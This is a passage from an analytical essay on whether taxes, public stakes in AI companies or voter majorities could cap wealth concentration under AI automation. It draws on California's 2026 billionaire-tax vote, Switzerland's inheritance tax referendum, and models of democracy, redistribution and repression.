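Korinek and Lockwood also favor taxing tokens and robot services, such as home cleaning, only when consumers buy them. A tax on the AI that businesses use would make production less efficient and leave less to share. They treat taxes on computing hardware and robots as taxes on capital, which they would mainly hold back until consumption taxes no longer reach most of the economy's output. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI’s economic impact* (2025) says that token and compute taxes deserve serious study even though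 they would reduce the company's revenue.

A token tax would raise money, but it could not cap a reinvestor's share because it exempts the AI that the reinvestor's companies use to expand. A high enough tax on computing hardware could cap that share, but owners could escape by building data centers abroad.

| Measure | Could it cap a reinvestor's share? | How owners could escape |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | Only if profits pass the threshold and the promised share is large | Changing or breaking the promise |
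| Token tax on consumers | No | Most of their own AI use is already exempt |
| Tax on computing hardware or robots | Yes, at a high enough rate | Building the machines abroad |
| Public stakes in companies | Yes, if the stakes are large and the public reinvests most of the returns | Moving the company abroad or getting the law repealed |

### Whether governments have to act early

Anthropic (2026) proposes investment accounts for every American, partly funded with shares in AI companies, and argues that they must start "before disruption is visible" because accounts compound. A deposit of $1,000 that earns 5 percent a year is worth about $2,650 after twenty years but only $1,630 after ten. This is a good reason to start early if the government deposits a fixed sum, but not if a law takes half of a company's shares, since it would take the same fraction whenever it passed.

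The case for taking shares early is therefore political. Irwin and colleagues argue that governments must tax AI while they still depend on workers for revenue, because once that dependence ends they lose their reason to look after workers. Their evidence is a comparison with oil states, which makes the danger plausible but doesn't show when it would arrive. The concern also exists on the right. Angelo reports that Altman told Axios a senior Republican had worried about capital gaining far too much leverage over labor.

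Sweden shows that labor's leverage may not be enough. In 1976, most Swedish workers belonged to unions and could shut down factories by striking, yet LO could not get the Meidner plan through. The weaker version that did pass lasted only about eight years, even though companies still needed their workers. A measure passed while labor has leverage must also survive the elections held after labor has lost it.

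Norway and Alaska are better evidence for acting early, because both set their rules before most of the money arrived, when few people depended on it. Alaska's voters created their fund the year before oil began flowing through the state's main pipeline, and Norway passed its law in 1990, six years before the first deposit. Leading AI companies already have rich shareholders who would fight a large transfer, so the chance to act early has partly passed.

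Korinek and Lockwood give another reason not to wait. They describe public stakes as insurance, since the stakes would be worth little if AI disappointed and a great deal if it replaced workers and reduced revenue from taxes on their wages. But if the government buys shares at market prices, the price already includes the growth that investors expect, so the government earns more than an ordinary return only if AI exceeds those expectations. To move wealth from existing owners to the public, it must take the shares or buy them with taxes on those owners.

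### The state as an unaccountable owner

The main objection to public stakes is that they replace several powerful owners with one. Under Sanders's bill, seven commissioners would control half the votes in every large American AI company. The president would choose them from lists provided by the leaders of the Senate and the House, and the same party often controls all three offices.

The bill includes some safeguards. No more than four commissioners could belong to one party, none could own shares in an AI company covered by the law, and the president could remove them only for misconduct or poor performance. They would have to publish their votes every quarter and could not coordinate competing companies. But they would have to balance goals that can conflict, such as worker welfare, public safety and financial solvency, so they could justify very different decisions.

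Ownership may also weaken regulation. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) argues that a government with large stakes in AI companies would want their profits to grow, and might tolerate harm to workers and users. The American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, expects the government to protect established companies from new competitors. Norway faced a related conflict in November 2025, when parliament suspended the ethical exclusions of the country's sovereign wealth fund after the government warned that they might force the fund to sell its shares in the largest technology companies.

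A small stake reduces this danger but gives the public little control. Norway's 10 percent limit prevents its fund from running companies, and the founders of a company such as Anthropic could outvote a fund that holds ordinary shares. A government could instead give shares to citizens and forbid them to sell, as Growiec and colleagues recommend. That would avoid a single public owner, but small shareholders seldom vote, so a founder with a much larger stake could still control the company.

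## Whether majorities choose to use the power they have

When a few people own far more than everyone else, most voters could gain by taxing them and sharing out the money. Allan Meltzer and Scott Richard built a model of this in 1981, in which everyone pays the same tax rate on their income and the government divides the revenue equally. Voters choose the rate by majority, so the winning rate is the one preferred by the median voter, whose income is in the middle.

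Suppose five voters earn 20, 30, 40, 60 and 150, so the median income is 40 and the mean is 60. If tax revenue is shared equally and nobody works less, a 20 percent tax costs the median voter 8 and pays back 12. But taxes discourage work. If a tax at rate t shrinks everyone's income by a fraction t² (4 percent at a 20 percent tax, 25 percent at a 50 percent tax), the median voter does best at a rate of about 22 percent. If the richest voter's income then rises to 350, the mean becomes 100 and the median voter wants a rate of about 40 percent. A voter with no income would want 58 percent, the rate that raises the most money.

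The model therefore predicts that taxes rise with inequality, and that they would rise further if automation left most people without wages. In practice, taxes often don't rise with inequality. The top US income tax rate fell from 70 percent in 1980 to 37 percent today, while the share of income going to the richest grew. Rich countries with more unequal earnings don't generally redistribute more, either.

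Majorities may choose not to tax the rich more heavily for several reasons. Poor people vote less often than rich people, and some voters expect to become rich. Many also underestimate inequality. In a survey by Michael Norton and Dan Ariely (2011), Americans guessed that the richest fifth owned 59 percent of the country's wealth, when the true figure was about 84 percent. People who want higher taxes on the rich may also vote for a party that opposes such taxes because they agree with it about immigration or religion. A referendum avoids this last problem because people vote on the tax alone.

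### California's billionaire tax

California held such a referendum on November 3, 2026. A health care workers' union had proposed a one-time tax to replace federal money the state was losing for Medi-Cal, its health insurance program for people with low incomes. Under Proposition 40, billionaires who lived in California on January 1, 2026, would have owed 5 percent of their net worth, payable in 2027 or, at extra cost, over five years. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Proposition 40* (2026), the tax would generally have exempted real estate and retirement accounts, and 90 percent of the money would have gone to health care.

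Nobody presented the tax as a cap. According to the measure's findings, printed in the California Secretary of State's *Text of Proposed Laws*, billionaires' wealth had grown 7 percent a year since the 1980s, and the tax would "only modestly slow" that growth.

Technology billionaires responded with two measures of their own. Proposition 41 concerned tax transparency, and Proposition 42 banned new state taxes on personal property. If either had received more votes than Proposition 40, courts could have blocked the billionaire tax even if a majority had approved it.

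Voters rejected Proposition 40 by 52.8 to 47.2 percent in the November 9 count (Hwang, 2026, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked*). Later ballots narrowed the gap slightly, and on November 20 the Associated Press put the vote against it at 52 percent. Voters also rejected Proposition 41 but approved Proposition 42 with about 51.3 percent (Lost Coast Outpost, 2026, *Tax the Rich -- Sometimes*).

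Proposition 42 protects financial investments, business interests, intellectual property and digital assets, but not real estate. It also bans retroactive state taxes except in a declared emergency, according to The Jerusalem Post's *California voters pass ban on new personal property taxes*. Because the ban is in the state constitution, legislators can't override it, but voters can repeal it by a simple majority. The union plans to try again in 2028. The ban doesn't restrict the federal government.

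On the same day, Californians made permanent a higher tax on individual incomes above $371,000. Voters in Washington State upheld a 9.9 percent tax on household income above $1 million, and Colorado's voters adopted higher rates for higher incomes, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026).

### How much the tax would have raised

The union expected the tax to raise about $100 billion. The nonpartisan Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the legislature, expected tens of billions, and thought the state would probably lose less than $1 billion a year in income tax because of how billionaires responded. The Hoover Institution's *PROP 40* estimated that the tax would collect $40 billion at best and leave the state $25 billion worse off in the long run.

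Much of this disagreement is about income tax. Hoover counted the income tax lost from departing billionaires as a yearly loss that grows forever. If the first year's loss is L, the loss grows at a yearly rate g, and the state discounts future money at a yearly rate d, its present value is L/(d − g). To turn a gain of $40 billion into a loss of $25 billion, the present value of the lost income tax must be $65 billion.

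If d is 5 percentage points higher than g, that requires a first-year loss of $3.25 billion, about as much as all of California's billionaires pay, according to a paper co-written by one of the measure's drafters and cited in Newsweek's *California voters reject billionaire tax, exposing democratic divide* (2026). If the difference is only 2 points, a first-year loss of $1.3 billion is enough, though that is still more than the Legislative Analyst's Office expected. Hoover's conclusion therefore holds only if a large share of billionaires leave or the state gives great weight to the distant future. Hoover also points to possible losses of jobs and new companies, which neither calculation includes.

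Six of California's 214 billionaires reportedly left before the January deadline, and together they would have owed $27 billion (Munis 2026, *Only 6 billionaires left California over its proposed wealth tax*). The union had filed its proposal 77 days before the deadline, so the backdating did not surprise everyone. Supporters argued that 77 days was too short to change legal residence, a question the courts would have had to decide.

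Newsweek reports that Mark Zuckerberg instead promised in October to stay in California for eight years unless something unforeseen happened. In return, he would receive non-voting Meta shares that he could sell to pay the tax. The tax would have cost him billions of dollars, but he would have kept almost all his control of the company.

### Why Proposition 40 lost

Opponents spent $378 million, more than ten times as much as supporters. Google co-founder Sergey Brin alone gave over $100 million. The opponents' spending was less than 1 percent of the tax, even by Hoover's $40 billion estimate. If California's billionaires own $2 trillion and earn 5 percent a year, they make $378 million in less than a day and a half.

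Support for the tax fell during the campaign. The table combines polls reported in Nixon's *California's Proposed Billionaire Tax Gains Majority Support in New Poll* (2026), NBC Palm Springs' *California Voters Divided on Propositions 39 and 40, New Poll Finds* (2026), Newsweek and Bramwell's *Poll* (2026). The Public Policy Institute of California (PPIC) is a nonpartisan research group.

| | For | Against |
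|---|---|---|
| Berkeley poll, March | 52% | 33% |
| Berkeley poll, August | 48% | 41% |
| Berkeley poll, October | 45% | 43% |
| PPIC poll, October | 46% | 52% |
| Vote, November | 47% | 53% |

The polls covered different groups of people, so the comparison is rough. But opposition grew by about 20 points while support fell by only 5, which suggests the campaign mostly won over undecided voters.

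Heavy spending on California ballot measures doesn't always succeed. The huge sums behind several measures in 2022 were a poor investment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big day for California Democrats running statewide* (2022). The committee that led the fight against the billionaire tax also supported Proposition 41, which lost. The political scientist Elisabeth Gerber found in *The Populist Paradox* (1999) that business groups are much better at blocking ballot measures than at passing them. Her finding makes it more plausible that money helped defeat Proposition 40, and makes the passage of Proposition 42 more striking. Billionaires put $159 million into the Proposition 42 campaign, according to Yu, Hwang and Kuang's *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* (2026), but its advertisements featured firefighters and police officers worried about their pensions.

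*Californians fear billionaire tax will cause businesses to flee* (2026) reports a March poll in which 64 percent of voters worried that the tax would drive businesses out of the state and 54 percent worried that it would drive out billionaires. Yet the other Berkeley poll that month found 52 percent in favor of the tax, so some people must have supported it despite their worries. The fear that owners would leave also can't easily explain why voters kept the higher tax on large incomes, since people can leave to avoid that too. But that tax was already in force, and most of the people who paid it had stayed.

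Other voters may have objected to the union's design of the tax. It set aside nearly all the money for health care, while schools and other services would have lost funding if billionaires left and stopped paying income tax. The political scientist Thad Kousser called this "an unforced error". The state's largest teachers' union and Planned Parenthood both opposed the measure. Opponents also disliked the backdated deadline and the formula for valuing private companies, which added 7.5 times average profits to book value and might have valued some companies above their market price.

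Earlier votes offer some support for this explanation. In 2022, Californians rejected an income tax on about 43,000 multimillionaires that would have paid for electric-car rebates and wildfire prevention. KQED attributed the defeat to a complicated measure that divided Democrats. Massachusetts voters approved a tax on the rich the same year, and Auxier (2022) concluded in *Lessons From the 2022 State Ballot Measures* that the details matter.

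Proposition 42 bans wealth taxes however well they are designed, so its passage is evidence that voters' objections were not purely technical. But not everyone who voted against the billionaire tax, Proposition 40, wanted a ban, since the November 9 count showed about 176,000 more votes against Proposition 40 than for Proposition 42. Others may have been confused. In September, likely voters supported both the billionaire tax and the measures that could have canceled it, according to KQED's *California billionaires tax has slim lead in new poll* (2026).

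Any of these explanations could account for the result, since the tax would have passed if 3 voters in 100 had changed their minds. The explanations also overlap, because the design helped split the Democrats and the money let opponents publicize the split. The clearest finding seems to be that voters were willing to tax high incomes and that owners fought much harder against a tax on wealth. The difference matters greatly for owners who reinvest, because an owner whose shares grow by $1 billion a year and who sells none may owe almost nothing under the income taxes that voters approved.

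### Switzerland's inheritance tax

Swiss voters had rejected a much heavier tax a year earlier. The youth wing of the Social Democrats proposed taking 50 percent of any inheritance or gift above 50 million francs and spending the money on climate policy. On November 30, 2025, 78 percent of voters said no, and the proposal lost in every canton.

This proposal came closer to a cap than California's, because its rate was almost the 53 percent an inheritance tax would need in the earlier example with a 5 percent return. But the owners of family companies said their heirs would have to sell the companies to pay the tax, and some threatened to emigrate. The Swiss government warned that the country could lose revenue if they left.

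The Swiss accept taxes on wealth, which every canton levies each year, but they rejected a tax that would have broken up the largest fortunes, including those invested in companies where many of them work. A majority that accepts a small tax on wealth may therefore refuse a cap. Majorities do sometimes side against owners, as Berlin's did when it voted to take over large landlords' apartments.

### The AI industry's election money

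AI companies and their investors also spent heavily on the 2026 US elections, mostly to influence how the government regulates AI. Leading the Future, a group of political committees backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised about $125 million in 2025. It supports candidates who want light national rules instead of stricter state ones. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports stronger safeguards. Meta set up its own committees for state elections.

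The committees' early results were mixed. In the March primaries in Illinois, Leading the Future's Democratic committee supported Melissa Bean, who won, and Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost. In North Carolina, a committee linked to Public First Action helped Representative Valerie Foushee narrowly defeat a challenger from the left.

Since these groups disagree about regulation, their spending isn't evidence of a single class of owners acting together. Candidates who won with their help might still vote for higher taxes on capital. But the money may discourage even politicians who have never received any of it from proposing a cap, because they know how much owners could spend against them. In California, owners who compete in business cooperated once a tax threatened all of them.

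### Power without campaign money

Owners can influence a government even if they never donate to a campaign. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that officials depend on businesses to provide jobs and growth but can't order them to invest. If a new law makes investment less profitable, owners invest less, unemployment rises, and voters blame the government. Officials who foresee this avoid such laws without anyone asking them to. Political scientists call this influence the structural power of capital.

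California's governor, Gavin Newsom, behaved much as Lindblom would have expected. The top 1 percent of earners pay nearly half of the state's personal income tax, and Newsom feared that the billionaire tax would drive wealth out of the state, according to Fortune (2026). He tried to keep it off the ballot. In June, the union offered to cut the rate to 2 percent, but his office said the tax was still fundamentally flawed. He later endorsed Proposition 42 and called for a federal minimum tax on people worth at least $100 million, which they couldn't avoid by moving to another state.

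His concern about the budget was reasonable, but the top 1 percent includes over 100,000 taxpayers, and only a few hundred are billionaires. The drafters estimate that billionaires pay 2.4 percent of the state's income tax. The state would lose much more than that only if the tax also drove away people who didn't owe it, or their employers. Structural power can therefore depend as much on what officials fear as on what owners would do. Studies of migration have generally found that few owners leave because of a small wealth tax.

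Owners' structural power clearly has limits. Denmark taxed large fortunes at 2.2 percent for years without an economic collapse, and most rich democracies collect far more tax than they did a century ago. *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital* (1988), by Adam Przeworski and Michael Wallerstein, explains how a government can take money from owners without reducing investment, by taxing only what they consume.

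Suppose an owner earns $100 million in profit and invests $60 million of it. The government taxes profits at 50 percent but lets the owner deduct whatever they invest, so the owner pays $20 million in tax on the remaining $40 million and has $20 million left to spend. Investing another $1 million would reduce the owner's spending by only $500,000, because the tax bill would fall by $500,000. When the investment pays off, the government takes half of whatever the owner doesn't reinvest. The tax halves both the cost and the reward, so the rate of return stays the same and the owner has no reason to invest less.

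Ordinary owners may spend more now and invest less if they expect the tax to rise next year. Przeworski and Wallerstein found that a government can therefore lose investment while it is still debating a tax.

A tax on spending hardly works on owners who reinvest, because they spend almost nothing. Nearly all the money that a cap takes from them must come from what they would have invested. The government can then accept lower investment, or it can invest the proceeds itself through a public fund instead of spending them on people's lives this year.

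Reinvestors have one weakness that Lindblom's owners lack. An ordinary owner can respond to a tax by investing less and enjoying the money. A reinvestor doesn't want to spend it, so they can credibly threaten to invest elsewhere but not to stop investing altogether. A government that could stop them from moving their investment, through an agreement with other countries or by controlling something that owners need, would have much less reason to fear reinvestors than Lindblom's argument implies.

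### Whose preferences become policy

Even when most people want a policy, they may not get it. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) studied this in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, using 1,779 survey questions asked between 1981 and 2002 about proposed changes in US policy. For each change, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and people at the 90th income percentile, recorded which major interest groups were for or against it, and checked whether the government made it within four years.

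Gilens and Page found that middle-income support predicted policy fairly well on its own, but had almost no effect once they accounted for the preferences of affluent people and interest groups. The government adopted about 45 percent of proposals that four fifths of affluent people supported, but only 18 percent of those that one fifth supported.

Critics who reanalyzed Gilens and Page's data found that the affluent had less of an advantage. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien, 2017) found that majorities of affluent and middle-income Americans agreed on about 90 percent of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle 47 percent. Omar Bashir (2015) used simulations to show that Gilens and Page's test tends to underestimate the influence of ordinary citizens. Because the two groups'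 opinions are so similar, a small error in measuring either can make one appear to have all the influence.

Gilens and Page are right that strong support from middle-income Americans often fails to change policy, but their evidence doesn't establish that the rich decide everything. It is also weak evidence about billionaires, because they used people at the 90th percentile of income to represent the rich. Someone at that level earned roughly $146,000 a year in 2012 dollars and might well vote for a tax on fortunes above $1 billion.

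In their data, the government usually keeps its existing policy, which is another obstacle to a cap. Even proposals with overwhelming public support failed more than half the time. This favors owners who want to keep accumulating, because they only need policy to stay the same, while a majority that wants a cap has to change it. Proposition 42 increased the owners' advantage in California by making a constitutional amendment necessary.

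### Whether voters might be right to refuse

Voters may understand a cap and still reject it. In Korinek and Lockwood's harvesting model, people get the most consumption over time by letting capital grow and taxing it lightly. Someone who wants better hospitals in twenty years could reasonably prefer a modest tax on a huge fortune to a heavy tax on a smaller one.

Others may think that people have a right to keep what they acquired fairly, or that the government would use the money badly. Christina Starmans, Mark Sheskin and Paul Bloom argued in *Why People Prefer Unequal Societies* (2017) that most people dislike unfairness more than inequality. In experiments, people tend to share rewards equally when everyone has contributed equally, but they often accept unequal rewards for unequal work.

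History suggests that beliefs about fairness can also lead voters to tax the rich heavily. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied twenty countries over two centuries for *Taxing the Rich* (2016) and found that neither democracy nor high inequality reliably led to high taxes on the rich. The largest increases came with the world wars, when governments conscripted ordinary people to fight while some owners profited. Supporters of higher taxes could then argue that the rich should make a comparable sacrifice.

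Full automation might create a similar sense of unfairness. An owner could no longer claim to have earned a growing fortune through work, and many voters would have lost their wages through no fault of their own. But people might not all notice the change at once, as they do when a war begins. If public payments rose every year, many people might not mind that the owners' share was rising too.

The strongest reason to doubt a decision against a cap is that voters might not be able to reverse it later. Delay matters little when returns are low, but much more when they are high. Suppose reinvestors own 10 percent of all wealth and other owners save half of their returns. If voters wait four years for another election, the reinvestors' share rises to about 11 percent at a 5 percent return, and to about 17 percent at a 30 percent return. After 12 years at a 30 percent return, it is close to 40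 percent.

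## What a majority's power rests on when its labor is no longer needed

Voters who put off a cap on accumulation may later win an election and still fail to impose the cap. If the owners of most capital refused to pay, the government would have to force them, and it might lack the means. In the past, both governments and the groups that tried to overthrow them have depended on the cooperation of many ordinary people.

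In March 1920, right-wing troops seized Berlin and made the politician Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. The elected government fled, and a general strike cut off the capital's trains, water and electricity. Senior civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, and the central bank refused to give him money. He gave up after four days. But disobedience had also helped the coup begin, because most of the army's generals had been unwilling to fight other soldiers to protect the government.

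Kapp failed because he needed people who refused to work for him. Owners and rulers have depended on ordinary people in at least five ways, and each has given majorities some leverage. The table shows how that leverage could weaken if a small group owned the AI systems that did the work.

| What owners and rulers needed | How people used it | What AI labor could change |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | Strikes stopped production | Production continues without them |
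| Taxes on wages | Taxpayers demanded a say in government | Most revenue comes from a few owners |
| Soldiers | People got votes and benefits in return for service | Machines do most of the fighting |
| Public order | Crowds threatened to overthrow the government | Surveillance finds the organizers early |
| Obedient officials | Police, soldiers and clerks refused orders | Machines carry out the orders |

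Surveillance is already changing. *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy* (Boix 2021) reports that China had 176 million surveillance cameras by 2017. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho 2025) cites research finding that local governments in China responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, which then helped them suppress it.

Taxes could also become harder to collect. Carvalho imagines a family that converts its car factory to make robots, which then grow the family's food and do its housework. The family no longer sells cars or pays staff, so it has no sales, profits or payroll to tax. A wealth tax could still apply to the factory, but only if officials could value it and make the family pay.

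### Why elites shared power

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson developed an influential theory of how majorities got the vote, most fully in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006). In their account, an elite facing a revolt can use force, offer money or share power. People have little reason to trust an offer of money, because the elite can withdraw it once the threat of revolt has passed. The vote is a more credible promise because it lets people set taxes in later years, when they are no longer ready to revolt. Earl Grey, the prime minister who extended the British franchise in 1832, is believed to have said that he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution" (von Knebel 2026, *Tearing at the Seams?*).

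With industrialization, the elite had less to lose by sharing power. Landowners feared that voters would divide their estates, but a factory is harder to divide, and its owner can build the next one in another country. Factory owners also benefited from public schools that trained their workers. Refusing to share power also became more dangerous, because workers in crowded cities could organize more easily than farmers could.

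Full automation could reverse each of these changes. Owners would gain little from educating people they did not employ, and strikes would cost them nothing. They would also have more to fear from elections, because people without wages would have a strong reason to vote for redistribution. Trammell and Patel discuss the argument that the majority's political power would therefore disappear along with its economic power.

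The argument depends partly on which explanation of democracy is right. Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause of democracy, because countries with heavily armed populations are not noticeably more democratic. Libya had more than 15 guns per 100 people under Muammar Gaddafi, yet the rebels who overthrew him needed NATO's air power.

Von Knebel finds more support for the idea that governments extended the vote because they needed soldiers. Most European countries passed their universal suffrage laws around the time of major wars. In 1918, for example, Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men and many women over 30. This explanation is no more reassuring about automation, since a government with an army of machines would have less need to bargain with its citizens.

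The need for soldiers also helps explain high taxes on the rich. The top US income tax rate rose from 7 percent in 1915 to 77 percent in 1918. Scheve and Stasavage found that countries that fought the First World War with mass armies raised their top rates much more than countries that stayed out. They attribute this to the demand that the rich share the sacrifice. A war fought by machines would give ordinary people no basis for that demand.

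### When owners would choose force

*Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) models how a government that serves capital owners would respond to the threat of revolt. In the model, either a machine or a worker can do each of the economy's many tasks. A few people own all the capital, and everyone else lives on wages.

With 5 units of capital and 10 workers, a competitive market automates a third of the tasks, and owners receive a third of all income. With 90 units of capital and the same 10 workers, machines do 90 percent of the tasks, and owners receive 90 percent of the income. The wage is the same in both cases, so workers are no poorer but fall much further behind the owners.

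Some workers then get a chance to revolt. The revolt succeeds if enough of them join, but nobody knows exactly how many are needed. Each worker has a slightly inaccurate impression of the government's strength and uses it to guess what the others will do. A worker who joins gives up the wage, w, and bears a further cost, c, but receives a reward, b, if the revolt succeeds. A worker who is exactly undecided considers every level of turnout equally likely, and that worker's expected reward must equal the total cost of joining. The government therefore survives with probability (w + c)/b.

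Acemoglu and colleagues assume that b is β times capital income per worker, where β measures the strength of the threat. Suppose β is 4 and c is zero. With 5 units of capital and 10 workers, capital income per worker is half the wage, and the government has a 50 percent chance of surviving. With 10 units of capital, the chance falls to 25 percent.

A successful revolt takes everything the owners have. A single company ignores this danger when it automates because it adds so little to the risk. A government acting for all owners would consider the risk, and if it could only limit automation, it would choose the level of automation that maximized total wages.

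But the government can also tax income and spend the money on a public service that people lose if they revolt. Or it can repress them, which costs a fixed share of output and reduces the risk of a successful revolt to a fixed level.

The table compares the two policies when β is 4 and each dollar of public services is worth $3 to workers. Repression costs 30 percent of output and leaves a 5 percent risk of a successful revolt. For simplicity, the level of automation is the same under both policies. The last two columns give owners' expected income as a share of output, allowing for the risk that they lose everything.

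| Workers' share of income before tax | Best tax rate for owners | Chance of surviving with redistribution | Owners' income with redistribution | Owners' income with repression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 75% | 23% | 19% |
| 25% | 45% | 50% | 20% | 43% |
| 0% | 50% | 38% | 19% | 67% |

As workers' share of income falls, they have less to lose from a revolt and more to gain. Owners have to pay higher taxes and still end up less safe. In this example, repression costs 30 percent of output however unequal incomes are, which owners can more easily afford when they receive nearly all of that output. They switch to repression once workers' share falls below about 47 percent.

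A government that redistributes keeps automation below the market level to limit the risk of revolt, while one that represses pushes it above that level. The repressive government does this even though it reduces total output, because owners gain more from their larger share than they lose from the smaller total.

In the long-run version of the model, owners save a fixed share of their income, so capital accumulates and automation spreads. The government may repress from the start, or it may redistribute for a time and then switch to repression. Allowing companies to create new tasks for people does not change the point at which owners prefer repression.

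Redistribution lasts only if the threat of revolt is very weak or repression is very expensive. In the fully automated case in the table, repression would have to cost about 80 percent of output before owners preferred to redistribute. If the threat were much weaker, a small payment could remove the risk of revolt entirely. With β at 0.3, for example, a 10 percent tax would be enough in a fully automated economy, and owners would prefer it to repression. Acemoglu and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that redistribution never removes the whole risk.

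### Why owners might support a coup

The same calculation applies if the country starts as a democracy. Workers are then the majority and vote for the highest tax the government can collect. Owners can accept the tax, or overthrow the democracy and pay for repression.

With the costs in the table, if workers receive half of all income, owners do better under democracy as long as taxes stay below 62 percent. The limit falls to 43 percent when workers receive a quarter of income, and to about 34 percent when they receive nothing. A tax that took half of owners' returns, as a cap might, would therefore be tolerable to them at first, but they would gain from a coup by the time workers received only a quarter of income. If AI reduced the cost of repression to 5 percent of output and the risk of revolt to 1 percent, owners in a fully automated economy would gain from a coup whenever taxes exceeded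 6 percent.

The hopeful view requires that reinvestors cannot escape a cap and that majorities can still enforce it, but these two requirements partly conflict. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that owners' ability to hide capital or move it abroad is one limit on a democracy's taxes. Boix argues that owners tolerate democracy more easily when they can move their assets out of its reach. An international agreement that stopped capital flight would therefore make a cap possible, but it would also give owners a stronger reason to end democracy.

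### What the model leaves out

The model includes a detailed account of how workers coordinate a revolt but assumes that owners act together without difficulty. Owners compete with each other, and someone with 1 percent of all capital would get only 1 percent of the benefit of a coup but could go to prison if it failed.

Owners would also have to trust the coup's leader not to seize their capital. Russia arrested its richest man, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, in 2003 and took over most of his oil company. Jack Ma lost control of Ant after criticizing Chinese regulators. If owners saw an even chance of the new ruler seizing their capital, their expected income from repression in the fully automated case would fall from about 67 to 33 percent of output. They would then do better to accept a tax of up to two thirds than to support a coup.

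Assuming that repression costs a fixed share of output probably overstates its cost. Spending on repression would then grow as fast as the economy, but watching the same number of people should take a smaller share of output as the economy grows. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that AI could reduce the cost, which would strengthen their conclusion.

Repression could still fail eventually. If a revolt had a 5 percent chance of succeeding each year, a government would have only an 8 percent chance of lasting fifty years. The model's long-run results apply only if no revolt succeeds.

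Its assumption that the reward for revolting rises with owners' income matters even more, because it means people demand ever larger payments however well they already live. If they cared mostly about their own standard of living, a lower tax rate would satisfy them as the economy grew. After tenfold growth, a 5 percent tax would pay for as much as a 50 percent tax did before. Owners might then keep a democracy that provided good hospitals and pensions, but they would have less reason to keep one that tried to stop their share of wealth from rising.

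The model also omits law and habit, both of which may matter, judging from history. Boix counts 69 democracies that broke down between 1800 and 2007, none with an income per person above $10,000 in 1996 dollars. One reason may be that rich people care less about an extra dollar of tax. Boix also points out that voters can remove politicians who fail to respond to their problems, so democracies can correct themselves before people turn against democracy.

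This record is encouraging, but every rich democracy in it still needed its workers. The record also ends in 2007. In 2020 the V-Dem Institute, which rates political systems, stopped classifying Hungary as a democracy, although Hungary was well above that income level. The idea that rich people mind taxes less also doesn't apply to reinvestors, because they want every additional dollar to invest.

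### Power without work

Retired people already have a lot of political influence without working. In the 2020 US election, about three quarters of citizens aged 65 to 74 voted, compared with about half of those aged 18 to 24. Since 2011, British governments have generally raised the state pension each year by the highest of inflation, wage growth and 2.5 percent. Politicians protect pensions because they want retired people's votes, not because those people might strike.

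This is good evidence that individual voters do not need economic leverage while elections decide who governs. It is weaker evidence about a country where nobody works, because today's pensioners depend on institutions that working people run. Anyone cancelling an election today would also need the help of soldiers and officials, many of whom have retired parents.

Norway is a similar case at the national level. Oil made its government rich without making it authoritarian, and voters still decide how much of the money to spend. But Norway had given all adult men and women the vote by 1913, more than fifty years before it found large amounts of oil. Most Norwegians also kept working and paying taxes.

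A rentier state is a country whose government lives largely on income from natural resources. Such a government has less need to bargain with taxpayers, and it can use the money to buy loyalty and pay for police. In 2001 Michael Ross found that countries more dependent on oil tended to be less democratic. In a 2011 study that followed individual countries over long periods, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in 2014 that oil began to obstruct democracy around 1980, after many governments had taken control of their oil from foreign companies.

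If Ross and Andersen are right, oil is most dangerous to democracy when the government owns the income. Public stakes in AI companies could be dangerous for the same reason. A government funded by dividends would not need its citizens' taxes, and citizens without wages would depend on its payments. Private ownership would avoid this, but the government would then depend on a few owners for most of its revenue.

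Japan's samurai show that people who live on government payments can lose much of their income once the government no longer needs them. As a warrior class, they had received hereditary stipends, but Carvalho notes that their skill with swords was of little use against conscripted peasants with modern rifles. The government introduced conscription in 1873 and three years later replaced the stipends with bonds that paid much less. Thousands of samurai rebelled in 1877, and the conscript army defeated them.

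Europe's landed aristocracies had owned most of the capital and controlled the state, but they also lost power, though more slowly. Factories and railways grew faster than income from farmland, so a new class of owners overtook the aristocrats. In 1909 Britain's House of Lords rejected a budget that raised taxes on land and high incomes. The government stayed in office after two elections, and in 1911 Parliament ended the Lords' power to permanently block most laws.

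This history is evidence that even owners who control part of a legislature can lose to an elected majority. But Britain's economy was coming to depend more on industrialists and workers and less on landlords. In a fully automated economy, voters would be more like the landlords, with political rights left over from an economy that had needed them.

Owning shares would not fully protect voters either. Suppose they held half of all capital, but 1 percent of their share passed to the founders of new companies each year. After a century they would hold about 18 percent. They might be far richer than people are today and still have much less power over everyone else's capital.

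### The power to disrupt

Trammell and Patel argue that "real power" can come from being able to destroy things as well as from being needed to produce them, so people whose work is not needed might still have some. AI may spread the ability to destroy widely, for example by making it easier to build biological weapons. They hope that societies can preserve enough shared power to give people a say in law and the distribution of resources, without letting anyone devastate the world. They compare this to how people whose jobs no longer keep them fit can go to the gym instead of returning to physical work.

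However, disruption is a poor substitute for a strike. A strike needs many participants, so it gives more power to a large group than to a small one. A weapon that one person can use gives as much power to an opponent of redistribution as to a supporter. Governments would also have good reason to prevent such attacks, and the surveillance they used to do so could make peaceful opposition harder.

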